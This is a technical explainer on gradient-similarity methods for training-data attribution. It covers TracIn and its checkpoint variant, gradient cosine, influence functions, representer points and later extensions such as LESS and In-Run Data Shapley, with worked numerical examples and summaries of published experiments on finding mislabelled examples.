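# Gradient-similarity methods for training-data attribution: TracIn, representer points and gradient cosine

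## What does it mean to compare the gradients of two examples?

Training-data attribution is the study of how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does, such as labelling a particular photo "cat". *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines the task as taking a model, its training set and one example to explain, and returning a number for every training example. The most direct way to get these numbers is to delete each training example in turn, retrain the model and see what changed. This requires n extra models for n training examples, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, judge impractical for large models even at the biggest companies. *Concept Influence* (2026) divides the field into methods that retrain on many subsets of the data and methods that estimate the effect of retraining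 from gradients. Gradient-similarity methods belong to the second group and need relatively little computation. They compare the gradient of a training example, or the model's internal representation of it, with that of the example being explained.

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. There may be thousands or many billions of them, and θ denotes the whole list. An example z is an input together with the right answer, such as a photo and the label "cat". The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the network does on z. For a classifier, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, so it is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The per-example gradient g is the vector of derivatives of this loss, one for each parameter. An entry of 2 means that a tiny increase in that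 parameter raises the loss on z by about twice the increase.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, takes an example (in practice a small batch), computes its gradient and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Training repeats the step thousands or millions of times. Developers often save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. The same example has a different gradient at each checkpoint because θ has changed in between. An example can affect a network trained this way only through the gradients it supplies, and Hammoudeh and Lowd give this as the basic reason to look for its influence in those gradients.

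### One step on z, and the loss on z'

Let z' be the query example, whose prediction or loss we want to explain, and let g' be its gradient at the same θ. The query doesn't have to come from a test set, but it needs a label because we can't compute the loss without one. The score concerns the model's prediction if we use the predicted label, and any error in that prediction if we use the true label.

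Now suppose training takes one step on z. How much does the loss on z' change? For a short step, the change in any smooth function is roughly its gradient times the distance moved:

ℓ(θ_new, z') ≈ ℓ(θ, z') + g'·(θ_new − θ) = ℓ(θ, z') − η g·g'

So the loss on z' falls by about η times g·g', the gradient dot product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. A parameter contributes a positive amount if moving it in one direction lowers both losses, and a negative amount if moving it to lower one loss raises the other. The reason to use the dot product rather than another way of comparing two vectors is just that it follows directly from the update rule.

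Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, build their method TracIn on this argument, adding up these products over the course of training. To check the approximation, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at single training steps for 100 random test images, using a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.978. The formula needs small steps because it drops terms of order η². It also assumes that each step is −ηg, as in plain gradient descent, but optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it.

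If the dot product is positive, the step on z lowers the loss on z', and z is a proponent of z'. If it is negative, the step raises that loss, and z is an opponent. If it is zero, the gradients are at right angles and the step doesn't change the loss on z' to first order, though it may still affect z' through later steps. The dot product is symmetric, so a step on z' would change the loss on z by the same amount as a step on z changes the loss on z'.

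The size of the dot product is harder to interpret because it depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. The length, or norm, of a gradient g is ‖g‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gradient cosine is the dot product divided by both norms, g·g' / (‖g‖‖g'‖). It lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on direction. For example, consider a toy network with two parameters and a query gradient g' = (1, 0). A training example with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with the query and a cosine of 0.6. A second example with gradient (30, 40) has a dot product of 30 and the same cosine. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the first example lowers the query's loss by about 0.03, and a step on the second lowers it by about 0.3. The dot product correctly predicts this difference, but the second example is not necessarily ten times as relevant to the query,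 since gradients are usually long for examples that the model fits badly.

The simplest classifier shows what two gradients can have in common. It multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Let r be the residual: the vector of predicted probabilities, minus 1 in the entry for the right class. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, show that for this model

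g·g' = (r·r')(x·x')

The score is the similarity of the two examples' errors, r·r', times the similarity of their inputs. r·r' is never negative when the examples share a label, and never positive when there are only two classes and the labels differ. A training example that the model already gets almost perfectly right has a residual close to zero, so it scores close to zero on every query, even a near-copy of itself. This follows from the one-step argument, because a training step on an example with almost no loss left hardly moves the parameters.

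### Predicting the effect of removal

Influence functions use second derivatives to estimate the result of the deletion experiment without retraining. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how the slope in each parameter changes as any other parameter moves. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this technique from robust statistics to neural networks. If the loss on z counted for slightly more in training, the best parameters would shift by −H⁻¹g per unit of extra weight. Removing z amounts to an extra weight of −1/n, so the predicted rise in the loss on z' after removal is (1/n) g'·H⁻¹g. A positive value marks z as a proponent, as before. The derivation assumes that the parameters are at the minimum of a strictly convex training loss, which is not true of deep networks. In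 practice, users add a positive constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H so that the inverse exists and stays stable. The method also requires a lot of computation. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and even Koh and Liang's shortcut, which never writes the matrix out, needs a separate iterative calculation for each query.

The formula for the influence function looks like a gradient dot product with a matrix in the middle. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive both scores from one thought experiment. They imagine training the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once without z. They approximate the summed training loss by a linear function with gradient G, and add a penalty (λ/2)‖Δθ‖² to keep the parameter change Δθ small. The change that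 minimizes this penalized loss is −G/λ with z and −(G − g)/λ without it. These differ by g/λ, so leaving z out raises the loss on z' by g·g'/λ. If the approximation to the training loss is quadratic instead, and the model has converged, the same steps give the influence function with damping λ. Removing the curvature from the damped influence function therefore leaves the gradient dot product, scaled by 1/λ.

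### Three questions

These scores do not all estimate quite the same quantity. They are used to answer at least three questions, and a score that does well on one may do badly on another.

One question is which training examples lowered this loss during training, and TracIn addresses it. Hammoudeh and Lowd call its perspective "orthogonal" to that of the other methods, because it holds the training set fixed and tracks how the parameters change over time.

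Another question is what the model would do if z had never been in the training set. Influence functions are meant to answer this question, but it is less well defined than it sounds. Training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats a training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and removing an example shifts that distribution. Wei and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that someone who has downloaded a finished model cannot retrain it without z and can only measure how sensitive the model now is to z under further training. They argue that gradient methods applied to a final model approximate this sensitivity rather than the effect of removing z.

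Comparing gradients can also show which examples the model treats as alike. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) trained a network to align satellite images with building maps, using training data that was itself badly aligned. After three rounds of training and realignment, the median error had fallen from 18 pixels to 3.5. They explain this by saying that the network averages the noisy labels of inputs it cannot easily tell apart, so the errors cancel. To find those inputs, they calculate how far a parameter change that moves the output on one input would also move the output on another. For a network with a single output, this is again a dot product of gradients, and dividing it by the norms of both gradients gives a cosine.

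Charpiat and colleagues deliberately use gradients of the output rather than the loss. They argue that once training has converged, the remaining loss gradient is mostly label noise and points in random directions. Hanawa and colleagues credit them with the dot product and cosine of *loss* gradients, which are different measures.

Two cases show how these questions differ. Suppose the training set holds two identical copies of a photo, and the query is a third, very similar one. Both copies lowered the query's loss during training, so both deserve credit. But deleting either one would change almost nothing, because the other remains. Garima and colleagues use this case to argue that the effect of removal is the inferior question. That seems too strong, because someone deciding whether to keep a single example needs to know what removing it would do. Now suppose a training photo of a dog is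 labelled "cat", and the query is a similar photo labelled "dog". A comparison of output gradients ignores the labels and can rank the two as close neighbours, while a comparison of loss gradients will tend to identify the training photo as an opponent.

The same ambiguity affects published evaluations. Hanawa and colleagues test, among other things, whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the same class as the query. This is a reasonable test of similarity, but the example whose removal would most hurt performance on the query need not share its label. Garima and colleagues plant wrong labels in the training set and count how many each method finds. Wei and colleagues compare scores with the results of actual further training. A poor result on one of these tests is only weak evidence about the other two.

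### A common template

Most of the methods fit one formula all the same:

score(z, z') = φ(z)·M·φ(z')

Here φ turns an example into a vector, and the matrix M weights the comparison. If M is the identity matrix, the score is a plain dot product. In the table, h(z) stands for the activations of the network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes its output.

| Method | φ(z) | M | Question it suits best |
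|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | loss gradients at the saved checkpoints, joined into one long vector | diagonal, with the learning rate for each checkpoint | history |
| Gradient cosine | g / ‖g‖ | identity | likeness |
| Representer points | h(z) | identity times a weight that depends on z | which examples make up the output score |
| Representation similarity | h(z), often divided by its norm | identity | likeness |
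| Influence functions | g at the final parameters | inverse of the damped Hessian, divided by n | removal |

Representer points fit this form least well. The method writes the network's output score as a sum with one term per training example, and the weight in each term depends on how the loss on that example changes with the network's output. M therefore differs between training examples, and swapping z and z' changes the score. The method also explains the output score rather than the loss, so a positive term means that z raised the score for a class, which helps the prediction on the query only if that class is correct.

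The split between φ and M is partly arbitrary. When H has only positive eigenvalues, its inverse is the product of two copies of H^(−1/2), and Hanawa and colleagues use this to rewrite the influence function as a plain dot product of vectors H^(−1/2)g. Like the gradient dot product, it then depends on the lengths of the vectors.

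## How does TracIn turn a training run into scores?

A single step on z lowers the loss on z' by about η g·g'. TracIn adds up this effect over all the training steps that used z. Garima and colleagues start with an exact version of this sum, which takes too much computation to be practical, and simplify it so that it needs only ordinary saved checkpoints.

### Dividing up the fall in the query's loss

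Suppose that each training step uses one example, and let θ_t be the parameters just before step t. If we measured the loss on z' before and after every step, we could assign each fall or rise to the example that caused it. The idealised score of z is the total over its own steps:

TracInIdeal(z, z') = Σ [ℓ(θ_t, z') − ℓ(θ_{t+1}, z')], over the steps t that used z

Garima and colleagues prove that the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on z' during training. Each step uses one example, so adding all the scores means adding the changes in loss at all the steps. Each intermediate loss appears in this sum twice, with a minus sign as the loss after one step and with a plus sign as the loss before the next, so it cancels. For example, a ten-class classifier that starts by spreading its probability evenly has a loss of about 2.3. If training brings the loss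 on z' down to 0.1, the scores sum to about 2.2.

This involves no approximation, but the division depends on the order in which training visited the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that two identical copies of an example can get very different idealised scores, sometimes several orders of magnitude apart, because training reaches them at different times. The score also leaves out how z affects later steps by changing the parameters they start from.

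The bigger problem is practical, because we would have to know z' before training and measure its loss after every step. Real training also uses a batch of examples at each step, so several examples contribute to each change in loss.

### From loss changes to gradient products

The first-order approximation lets TracIn divide the effect of a batch among its examples. A step on a batch of b examples moves the parameters by −η times the average of their gradients, so the predicted fall in the loss on z' is a sum with one term per example. TracIn gives each example its own term, (η/b) g·g'. Suppose a batch holds two examples whose dot products with the query are 3 and −1, and the learning rate is 0.01. The predicted fall is 0.01, of which the first example gets 0.015 and the second gets −0.005. Dividing the fall equally would give each example 0.005 and hide that the second is an opponent.

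Adding up these terms gives the score that Garima and colleagues call TracIn:

TracIn(z, z') = Σ (η_t/b) g_t·g'_t, over the steps t whose batch contained z

Both gradients are evaluated at θ_t. The one-step assumptions of small steps and plain gradient descent still apply, and the lemma now holds only approximately.

Logistic regression with two weights and no bias term is small enough to check by hand. The model gives label 1 a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), where w is the weight vector and x is the input. For an example with label 1, the loss is −log p and its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − p)x. Let z be the input (1, 0) and z' the input (1, 1), both with label 1, and let the learning rate be 0.1. At w = (0, 0), the model gives both examples a probability of 0.5, so their gradients are g = (−0.5, 0) and g' = (−0.5, −0.5). The dot product of the gradients is 0.25, and multiplying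 it by the learning rate gives a TracIn term of 0.025.

The real step moves w to (0.05, 0), and the loss on z' falls by 0.0247, from 0.69315 to 0.66846. The predicted fall is slightly too large because the loss curve flattens as p rises. In a convex model like this one, the error always has this sign, so over a long run the first-order scores add up to more than the true fall. A consistent bias like this would not show up in the correlation of 0.978 that Garima and colleagues found between predicted and actual changes. The bias matters little for ranking examples, but it does matter when reading the scores as shares of a total.

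### Checkpoints in place of steps

TracIn still needs the parameters at every step and a record of which examples were in each batch. Garima and colleagues therefore use k checkpoints, θ_1 to θ_k, and calculate the gradients of *all* the training examples at each one:

TracInCP(z, z') = Σ η_i g_i·g'_i, over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k

Here g_i and g'_i are the gradients at checkpoint i, and η_i is the learning rate in the training leading up to it. The formula assumes that, between checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. It uses the gradients at the next checkpoint in place of those at the moment of the visit. It also omits the factor 1/b, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every example.

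In the logistic regression, suppose the two checkpoints are w = (0, 0) and w = (1, 0). At the second, the model gives both examples a probability of 0.731. The dot product is 0.269² = 0.0723, so the term is 0.0072. The TracInCP score is 0.025 + 0.0072, or about 0.032.

Training rarely meets the assumption that it visits each example only once between checkpoints. In the paper's main experiment, the checkpoints are 30 epochs apart (an epoch is one pass over the training data), so training visits each example 30 times between them. Garima and colleagues say that only the lemma needs the assumption, and that the score is useful without it. That seems right for rankings, since visiting every example 30 times scales all the scores equally, but the scores no longer sum to the fall in loss.

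With checkpoints, the score instead estimates how much the loss on z' would have fallen if training had taken a step on z at each checkpoint, whether or not it did. Identical copies of an example therefore get identical scores, and we can score an example that was never in the training set. Garima and colleagues see one advantage in this, because the order of the data is an accident of a particular run. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that TracInCP routinely outperforms the step-by-step version on many tasks, although the step-by-step version found mislabelled digits slightly faster in the original paper.

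TracIn requires one gradient per training example per checkpoint, so five checkpoints and a million examples require five million gradients. These gradients do not depend on the query, so users can calculate them once and store them, usually after shrinking them by random projection. Each new query then requires only one more gradient per checkpoint. If the query has no label, the TracIn paper (Pruthi et al., 2020) suggests using the gradient of its prediction score instead of its loss.

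### Which checkpoints to use

Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from when the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. They advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, or after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. On the digit images, they compared TracInCP with scores calculated at every training step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with those scores better than the last checkpoint did. Checkpoints at large drops in the loss also did better than the same number at even intervals.

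Suppose training in the logistic regression example continues to w = (5, 0), where the model gives both examples a probability of 0.993. The term for z is now 0.0000045, about 1/5,600 of its starting value, so the final gradients show almost no trace of how z lowered the query's loss early on. A training example with the same input as z but the opposite label would have a gradient about 150 times as long as z's. A ranking from the last checkpoint alone can therefore depend mostly on the few examples that the model still fits badly, and on minute differences among the rest. This is probably why Garima and colleagues warn that using only the final model could give noisy results.

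The examples TracIn finds also depend on the checkpoint. When Garima and colleagues searched for mislabelled photos, they found relatively many deer and frogs using the checkpoint at epoch 30, and more trucks using the one at epoch 150. They suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

The choice of checkpoints varies a lot between papers. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses three checkpoints at substantial drops in validation loss. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses five evenly spaced checkpoints for one text task and averages the scores over 20 training runs, which should reduce the influence of any one run's random order. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) use only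 the final checkpoint, the second to save computation. With one checkpoint, the learning rate multiplies every score by the same constant, so the score is effectively the gradient dot product at the final parameters. A published result for "TracIn" may therefore be based on a score that uses no information from earlier in training.

### The original experiments

Garima and colleagues evaluated TracIn mainly by using it to find wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. They first trained a network on the correct labels. Then they changed the labels of 10% of the photos, each to the wrong class to which this network gave the highest probability, which makes the errors harder to spot than random ones. They trained a network on the altered data and ranked the photos by self-influence, which tends to be high for mislabelled examples because the model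 fits them badly.

The first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the photos with altered labels. The same portion of the rankings from influence functions and representer points contained fewer than 50% each. Correcting the labels found with TracInCP also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found with either of the other methods. To keep the computation manageable, TracInCP and influence functions were applied only to the network's last layer, which representer points use by design.

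The result was strong for 2020, but the experiment tested only part of the method. Self-influence compares an example with itself, so the experiment didn't check whether TracIn finds the right training examples for a separate query. Much of TracInCP's lead may also come from its use of earlier checkpoints. Both rival methods used the network from the end of training, when it fitted 99.6% of the training labels, including most of the wrong ones.

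The learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 90, 180 and 240, so weighting by learning rate gave the first three of the nine checkpoints about 90% of the total weight. Weighting all nine equally still gave similar results, which Garima and colleagues take as a reason to leave the learning rate out for simplicity. The late checkpoints probably added little either way, because most gradients were small by then.

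### When the optimiser is not plain gradient descent

Few large models are trained with plain gradient descent. Many optimisers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With momentum at 0.9, a common setting, a gradient g causes only a tenth of its total parameter movement in the step where it is computed. This has a limited effect on TracInCP because the total movement is still proportional to g.

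Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes the direction of the step as well. It keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, both with one entry per parameter. Leaving aside a correction for the first steps, the update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², θ_new = θ − η m/(√v + ε)

with all operations applied entry by entry. The constants β₁ and β₂ are a little below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Parameters whose gradients are usually small get relatively large steps, so a match between g and g' in those parameters counts for more than it does in the plain dot product.

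In the logistic regression, Adam's first step on z at w = (0, 0) moves the first weight by the full 0.1 instead of 0.05, because m/√v is the sign of the gradient on that step. The loss on z' falls by 0.049, about twice the 0.025 that TracIn predicts. Garima and colleagues noted that the derivation would need changes for other optimisers, but they expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form. They used it unaltered on a model of Californian house prices trained with Adam.

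Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted the formula to choose training data for language models. Their question is which examples, out of about 270,000 pairs of instructions and responses, would most improve a model on a task for which they have only a few sample questions. They replace the training gradient with the step that Adam would take:

score(z, z') = Σ η_i cos(g'_i, Γ_i(z)), over the checkpoints i

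Γ_i(z) is m/√v after the moving averages m and v are updated with the gradient of z, and η_i is the average learning rate over an epoch. Using each step's own learning rate could give an example a higher score just because it came up earlier in the epoch. The query z' keeps its ordinary gradient because no training step uses it, so swapping z and z' changes the score. Xia and colleagues use cosine similarity because the dot product strongly favours short responses, whose gradients tend to have large norms.

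Calculating Γ requires the averages m and v, which exist only once training has begun. The checkpoints also depend on which data is chosen, and the scores are needed to choose it. Xia and colleagues get around both problems with a warm-up run. They train the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the data, save a checkpoint and the optimiser's averages after each epoch, and use these to score all the candidates. Then they train a model on the top-scoring 5%.

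This worked well with the language model Llama 2 7B, where the selected 5% averaged 49.3 over three tests, against 46.0 for a random 5%. Using one checkpoint instead of four lowered the average to 47.8, so about half of the gain depended on the extra checkpoints. The warm-up also mattered, because gradients from the original model gave 46.2, hardly better than the random 5%.

The correction for Adam itself added less. When Xia and colleagues used all the data for the warm-up, the Adam formula averaged 50.5 across three tests and the formula for plain gradient descent averaged 49.7, though the plain formula did slightly better on one test. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore did not depend on the correction.

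Γ would also give a nonzero score to a candidate whose gradient is zero, because with the usual β₁ of 0.9, nine tenths of m comes from gradients that the optimiser had already seen. All candidates share this part of m, so it should affect their ranking less than the sign of their scores, but it makes a positive score weaker evidence that z itself is a proponent. It may also help explain why Xia and colleagues found no candidates with negative scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

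### Scoring while the model trains

If we know the queries before training starts, we can calculate TracIn's terms at the actual training steps instead of at checkpoints. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called In-Run Data Shapley. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each player gets the amount they add to a group of other players, averaged over the groups they could join. Applying this rule to training data normally requires retraining a model on a great many subsets of the data.

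Wang and colleagues apply the Shapley value to one training step at a time. The players are the examples in the batch, and the payoff for any subset is the fall in the loss on z' when the step uses only that subset. In the first-order approximation, this payoff is a sum of terms η g·g', one per example. Each example adds the same amount whichever others are present, so that amount is its Shapley value. The first-order form of In-Run Data Shapley is therefore the same as step-by-step TracIn, except that Wang and colleagues count a fall in loss as negative. They also derive a second-order form with a term for interactions within the batch, which lowers the score of an example that has near-copies in the batch.

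What makes the method cheap is a way to get the dot products without writing out any per-example gradient. Take a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. As with the simplest classifier, the dot product of two examples' gradients for that layer is the product of two much shorter dot products:

(a·a')(δ·δ')

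For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients, already produces a and δ for every example in the batch. Wang and colleagues add the query to the batch, calculate the scores and leave the query out of the parameter update.

In a test with GPT-2, a small language model, training with first-order scores took about as long as ordinary training, while calculating each example's gradient separately was more than 30 times slower. The predicted changes in loss were generally within 10% of the true ones at each step. This method doesn't require choosing or storing checkpoints or making a second pass over the data, and the scores can cover all the layers. But scoring at each step makes the scores depend on the order of the data again, so identical copies of an example can get different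 scores.

The method's main requirement is that the queries be known before training. This requirement is met when the aim is to improve performance on a fixed validation set. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of text, removed everything with a negative value for the validation set and trained again. The new model reached the same test loss in around 25% fewer steps. But someone who wants to explain a surprising answer from a finished model cannot use the method directly. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints for such cases, which makes the method similar to TracInCP. *Traceprop* (2026) notes that replaying training from checkpoints would reduce the efficiency that is the method's main attraction.

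The first-order formula also assumes plain gradient descent, though Wang and colleagues use it as an approximation when training with Adam. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, argue that this is a serious mistake, because Adam's step is not a sum of separate contributions from each example. On Adam's first step, for instance, two examples with equal gradients together move the parameters no further than one would alone. They make the contributions separable by treating the optimiser's past averages as fixed and approximating the division by √v with a linear function. On GPT-2, their version ran at 95% of normal training speed.

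How much the correction matters depends on the test. Within a single Adam run, scores from the plain formula had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects of one-step updates, and scores from the Adam version reached 0.999. When Ding and colleagues compared scores from separate runs with the two optimisers, the correlation was 0.11. Some of that disagreement may come from the runs taking different paths, as two runs with the *same* optimiser also would, so 0.84 is the better guide to the error from using the wrong formula.

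Retrieval results are harder to reconcile. Both groups used a partial copy of a training text as the query and checked where the original ranked. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked first among about 320,000 texts with the plain formula. Ding and colleagues, who used a smaller model and far less data, found that its average rank among about 1,000 texts was 166 with the plain formula and 3.4 with the Adam version. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the optimiser rather than the model and the data.

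## What are representer points, and what did later versions change?

Representer points divide a trained network's output scores among its training examples, whereas TracIn accounts for the fall in a query's loss over a training run. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method two years before TracIn. The name comes from the representer theorem, an older result about models that predict by measuring how similar a new input is to each training input.

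### The theorem

A classifier's last layer multiplies the hidden activations h(z) by a matrix W with one row per class (leaving out bias terms). This gives one score per class, f(z) = W h(z), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights in W small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, z_i) + λ‖W‖²

Suppose also that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of this objective is zero. Yeh and colleagues prove that the scores of any query z' are then

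f(z') = Σ α_i (h_i·h'), where α_i = −(1/(2λn)) ∂ℓ_i/∂f_i

Here h_i and h' are the last-layer features of z_i and z', and the weight α_i has one entry per class. Each term in the sum is a representer value.

The proof is short. By the chain rule, the gradient of ℓ_i with respect to W is the derivative with respect to the scores, times h_i. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero gives

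(1/n) Σ (∂ℓ_i/∂f_i) h_iᵀ + 2λW = 0

so W = Σ α_i h_iᵀ, and multiplying both sides by h' gives the theorem. The earlier layers can have any form. But the penalty is essential, because without it W would drop out of the equation and we could not solve for it.

For the usual classification loss, ∂ℓ_i/∂f_i is the residual r_i, so an example's weight for its own label is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability the model gives that label. If λ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, then 2λn = 20. An example whose label gets a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1/20 = 0.005, and one whose label gets 0.2 has a weight of 0.8/20 = 0.04. If the two share a label and each has a feature dot product of 20 with the query, they add 0.1 and 0.8 to the query's score for that label. The poorly fitted example contributes eight times as much, although both are equally similar to the query.

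### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its representer value is positive, and inhibitory if it is negative. For a class other than the example's own label, the weight is −p_j/(2λn), where p_j is the probability the model gives that class, so the weight is never positive. Many networks also have last-layer features that cannot be negative, so the dot products cannot be negative either. In such a network every horse photo is excitatory for "horse" and every other photo is inhibitory. The sign then depends only on the label, and anything more specific has to come from the size of the value.

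When there are more than two classes, a training example can be a "proponent" without being "excitatory", although Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the terms as synonyms. Suppose a training photo labelled "deer" gets probabilities of 0.69 for deer, 0.30 for cat and 0.01 for dog. The query is a photo of a dog, which the model gives 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. With the same λ, n and dot product as before, the deer photo changes the query's dog score by −0.01 and its cat score by −0.30. It is inhibitory for dog, the correct class, but it helps the prediction because it lowers the cat score much more.

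To recover the effect on the loss, we multiply each class's representer value by the negative of the query's residual for that class and sum over classes. This gives the last-layer gradient dot product, (r_i·r')(h_i·h'), divided by 2λn. With two classes, this quantity ranks the training examples in the same order as the representer values for the correct class, so the rankings can differ only with three or more classes.

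Explaining the model's score instead of its loss is useful when the model is confident and correct about the query, because loss-based attribution values are then close to zero. For over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test photos that Yeh and colleagues checked, influence functions gave exactly zero for every training example, while representer values remained usable.

### Explaining a model that is already trained

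Most networks do not end training at a stationary point of the penalised objective. Retraining with the penalty could produce a network that behaves differently, so Yeh and colleagues refit only the last layer:

1. Freeze all the earlier layers and record the original network's output probabilities, q_i, for every training example.
2. Starting from the original W, minimise the cross-entropy between q_i and the new outputs p_i, plus λ‖W‖². This problem is convex.
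3. Continue until the gradient is very close to zero, then calculate the weights α_i from the refitted layer.

The refit changes what the weights measure because its targets are the original network's outputs, q_i. Each weight α_i becomes (q_i − p_i)/(2λn), which no longer includes the label. If the original network gave a photo 0.95 for its label and the refitted one gives it 0.90, the weight in our example is 0.0025. This weight measures how far the penalty has moved the output from the original, not how badly the network fits the photo's label.

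As a sanity check, Yeh and colleagues refitted a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.001, which took less than a minute in total. The model's output probabilities and those rebuilt from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 on both training and test photos. This shows that the refit came close to a stationary point, but it is weak evidence about the individual terms because many different sums have the same total. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) proves that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same scores, and that this is always possible when there are more training examples than last-layer features.

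### The first experiments

The original label-correction test used a logistic regression that separated cars from horses in CIFAR-10. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, which cut test accuracy to 0.55. They checked the training photos in order of the size of α for the given label, corrected the errors and retrained. This ordering found as many wrong labels as influence functions did and led to higher test accuracy, and both methods beat checking at random. But the size of α here is (1 − p)/(2λn), and sorting by it is the same as sorting by training loss, so the test did not involve the similarity between examples.

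A case study on animal photos also used the similarities. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test photos of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photos were among the most inhibitory for "antelope". These four photos showed antelopes but were labeled as other animals, such as zebra or elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from the labels to suppress "antelope" when a larger object was present, and suggested allowing several labels per photo.

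The clearest advantage of representer points over influence functions was speed. On CIFAR-10, scoring all the training examples for one query took 0.1 seconds, after a single refit of about 7 seconds. Influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per query.

### Avoiding the refit

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, object that the refitted model is not the one we wanted to explain. They refitted a CIFAR-10 network with four values of λ, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and each value gave a different top three training photos for the same test photo. When they kept λ fixed, four different test photos with the same predicted class all got the same three training photos, in the same order. Differences in α outweighed differences in similarity, so the explanation depended more on the predicted class than on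 the test photo. This could also be why the same four photos turned up for all 12 antelopes.

Their alternative starts from the trained last layer W and takes one gradient step uphill, to a nearby W* with a slightly higher loss. If the average gradient at W is close to zero, a first-order expansion of the gradient around W* gives

W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σ H⁻¹g_i

where g_i is the last-layer gradient of z_i at W*, and H is the Hessian for the last layer only. Multiplying by h' again turns this into a sum over training examples. Each example gets an equal share of the score from W*, plus its own part of the correction from W* to W. There is no λ to choose, and the top-ranked photos hardly changed when Sui and colleagues varied the size of the uphill step twentyfold.

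This removes the dependence on λ but requires an inverse Hessian. The part of each term that affects the ranking is very close to a last-layer influence function for the score, a resemblance Sui and colleagues acknowledge. The sum also explains less of the score than it seems to, because W* is close to W by design. Most of the score is divided equally among the training examples, and the parts that differ between examples add up only to the small gap between W* and W.

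The measured gains were small. With 20% to 30% of labels flipped, the new version found about 3% more of the wrong labels than the original on images after checking 40% of the data, and about 1% more on film reviews. It can also explain XGBoost, a decision-tree method for which the original refit is not possible. The derivation assumes that the average gradient at W is roughly zero, and Sui and colleagues warn that stopping training early can break this assumption. Hammoudeh and Lowd nonetheless write that the new version does not presume a stationary point.

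### Penalties other than L2

The original theorem covers only L2 penalties. Models with more features than training examples often use an L1 penalty instead, λ Σ|w_j|, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, extend the theorem to this penalty and several others. For a linear model with an L1 penalty, the score is

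f(x') = Σ α_i Σ_j |w_j| x_ij x'_j, where α_i = −(1/(λn)) ∂ℓ_i/∂f_i

The inner sum runs over features, and x_ij is feature j of training example i. At the minimum, every nonzero weight satisfies (1/n) Σ (∂ℓ_i/∂f_i) x_ij = −λ sign(w_j). Multiplying both sides by −|w_j|/λ gives w_j = Σ α_i |w_j| x_ij, which is where the factor |w_j| comes from. Because of this factor, two texts count as similar only if they share words that the model uses.

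To test this, Tsai, Yu and colleagues removed the top 1% to 5% of training examples for a query, retrained the model and measured the change in the query's score. On 20,000 newsgroup posts with 1.36 million features, removing the examples that the new version ranked most positive lowered the score by an average of 3.7, compared with 2.5 for the L2 formula and 2.6 for influence functions. The L2 formula was at a disadvantage because its terms do not add up to the score of an L1 model. The new version took 61 milliseconds per query, compared with about 2,700 for influence functions.

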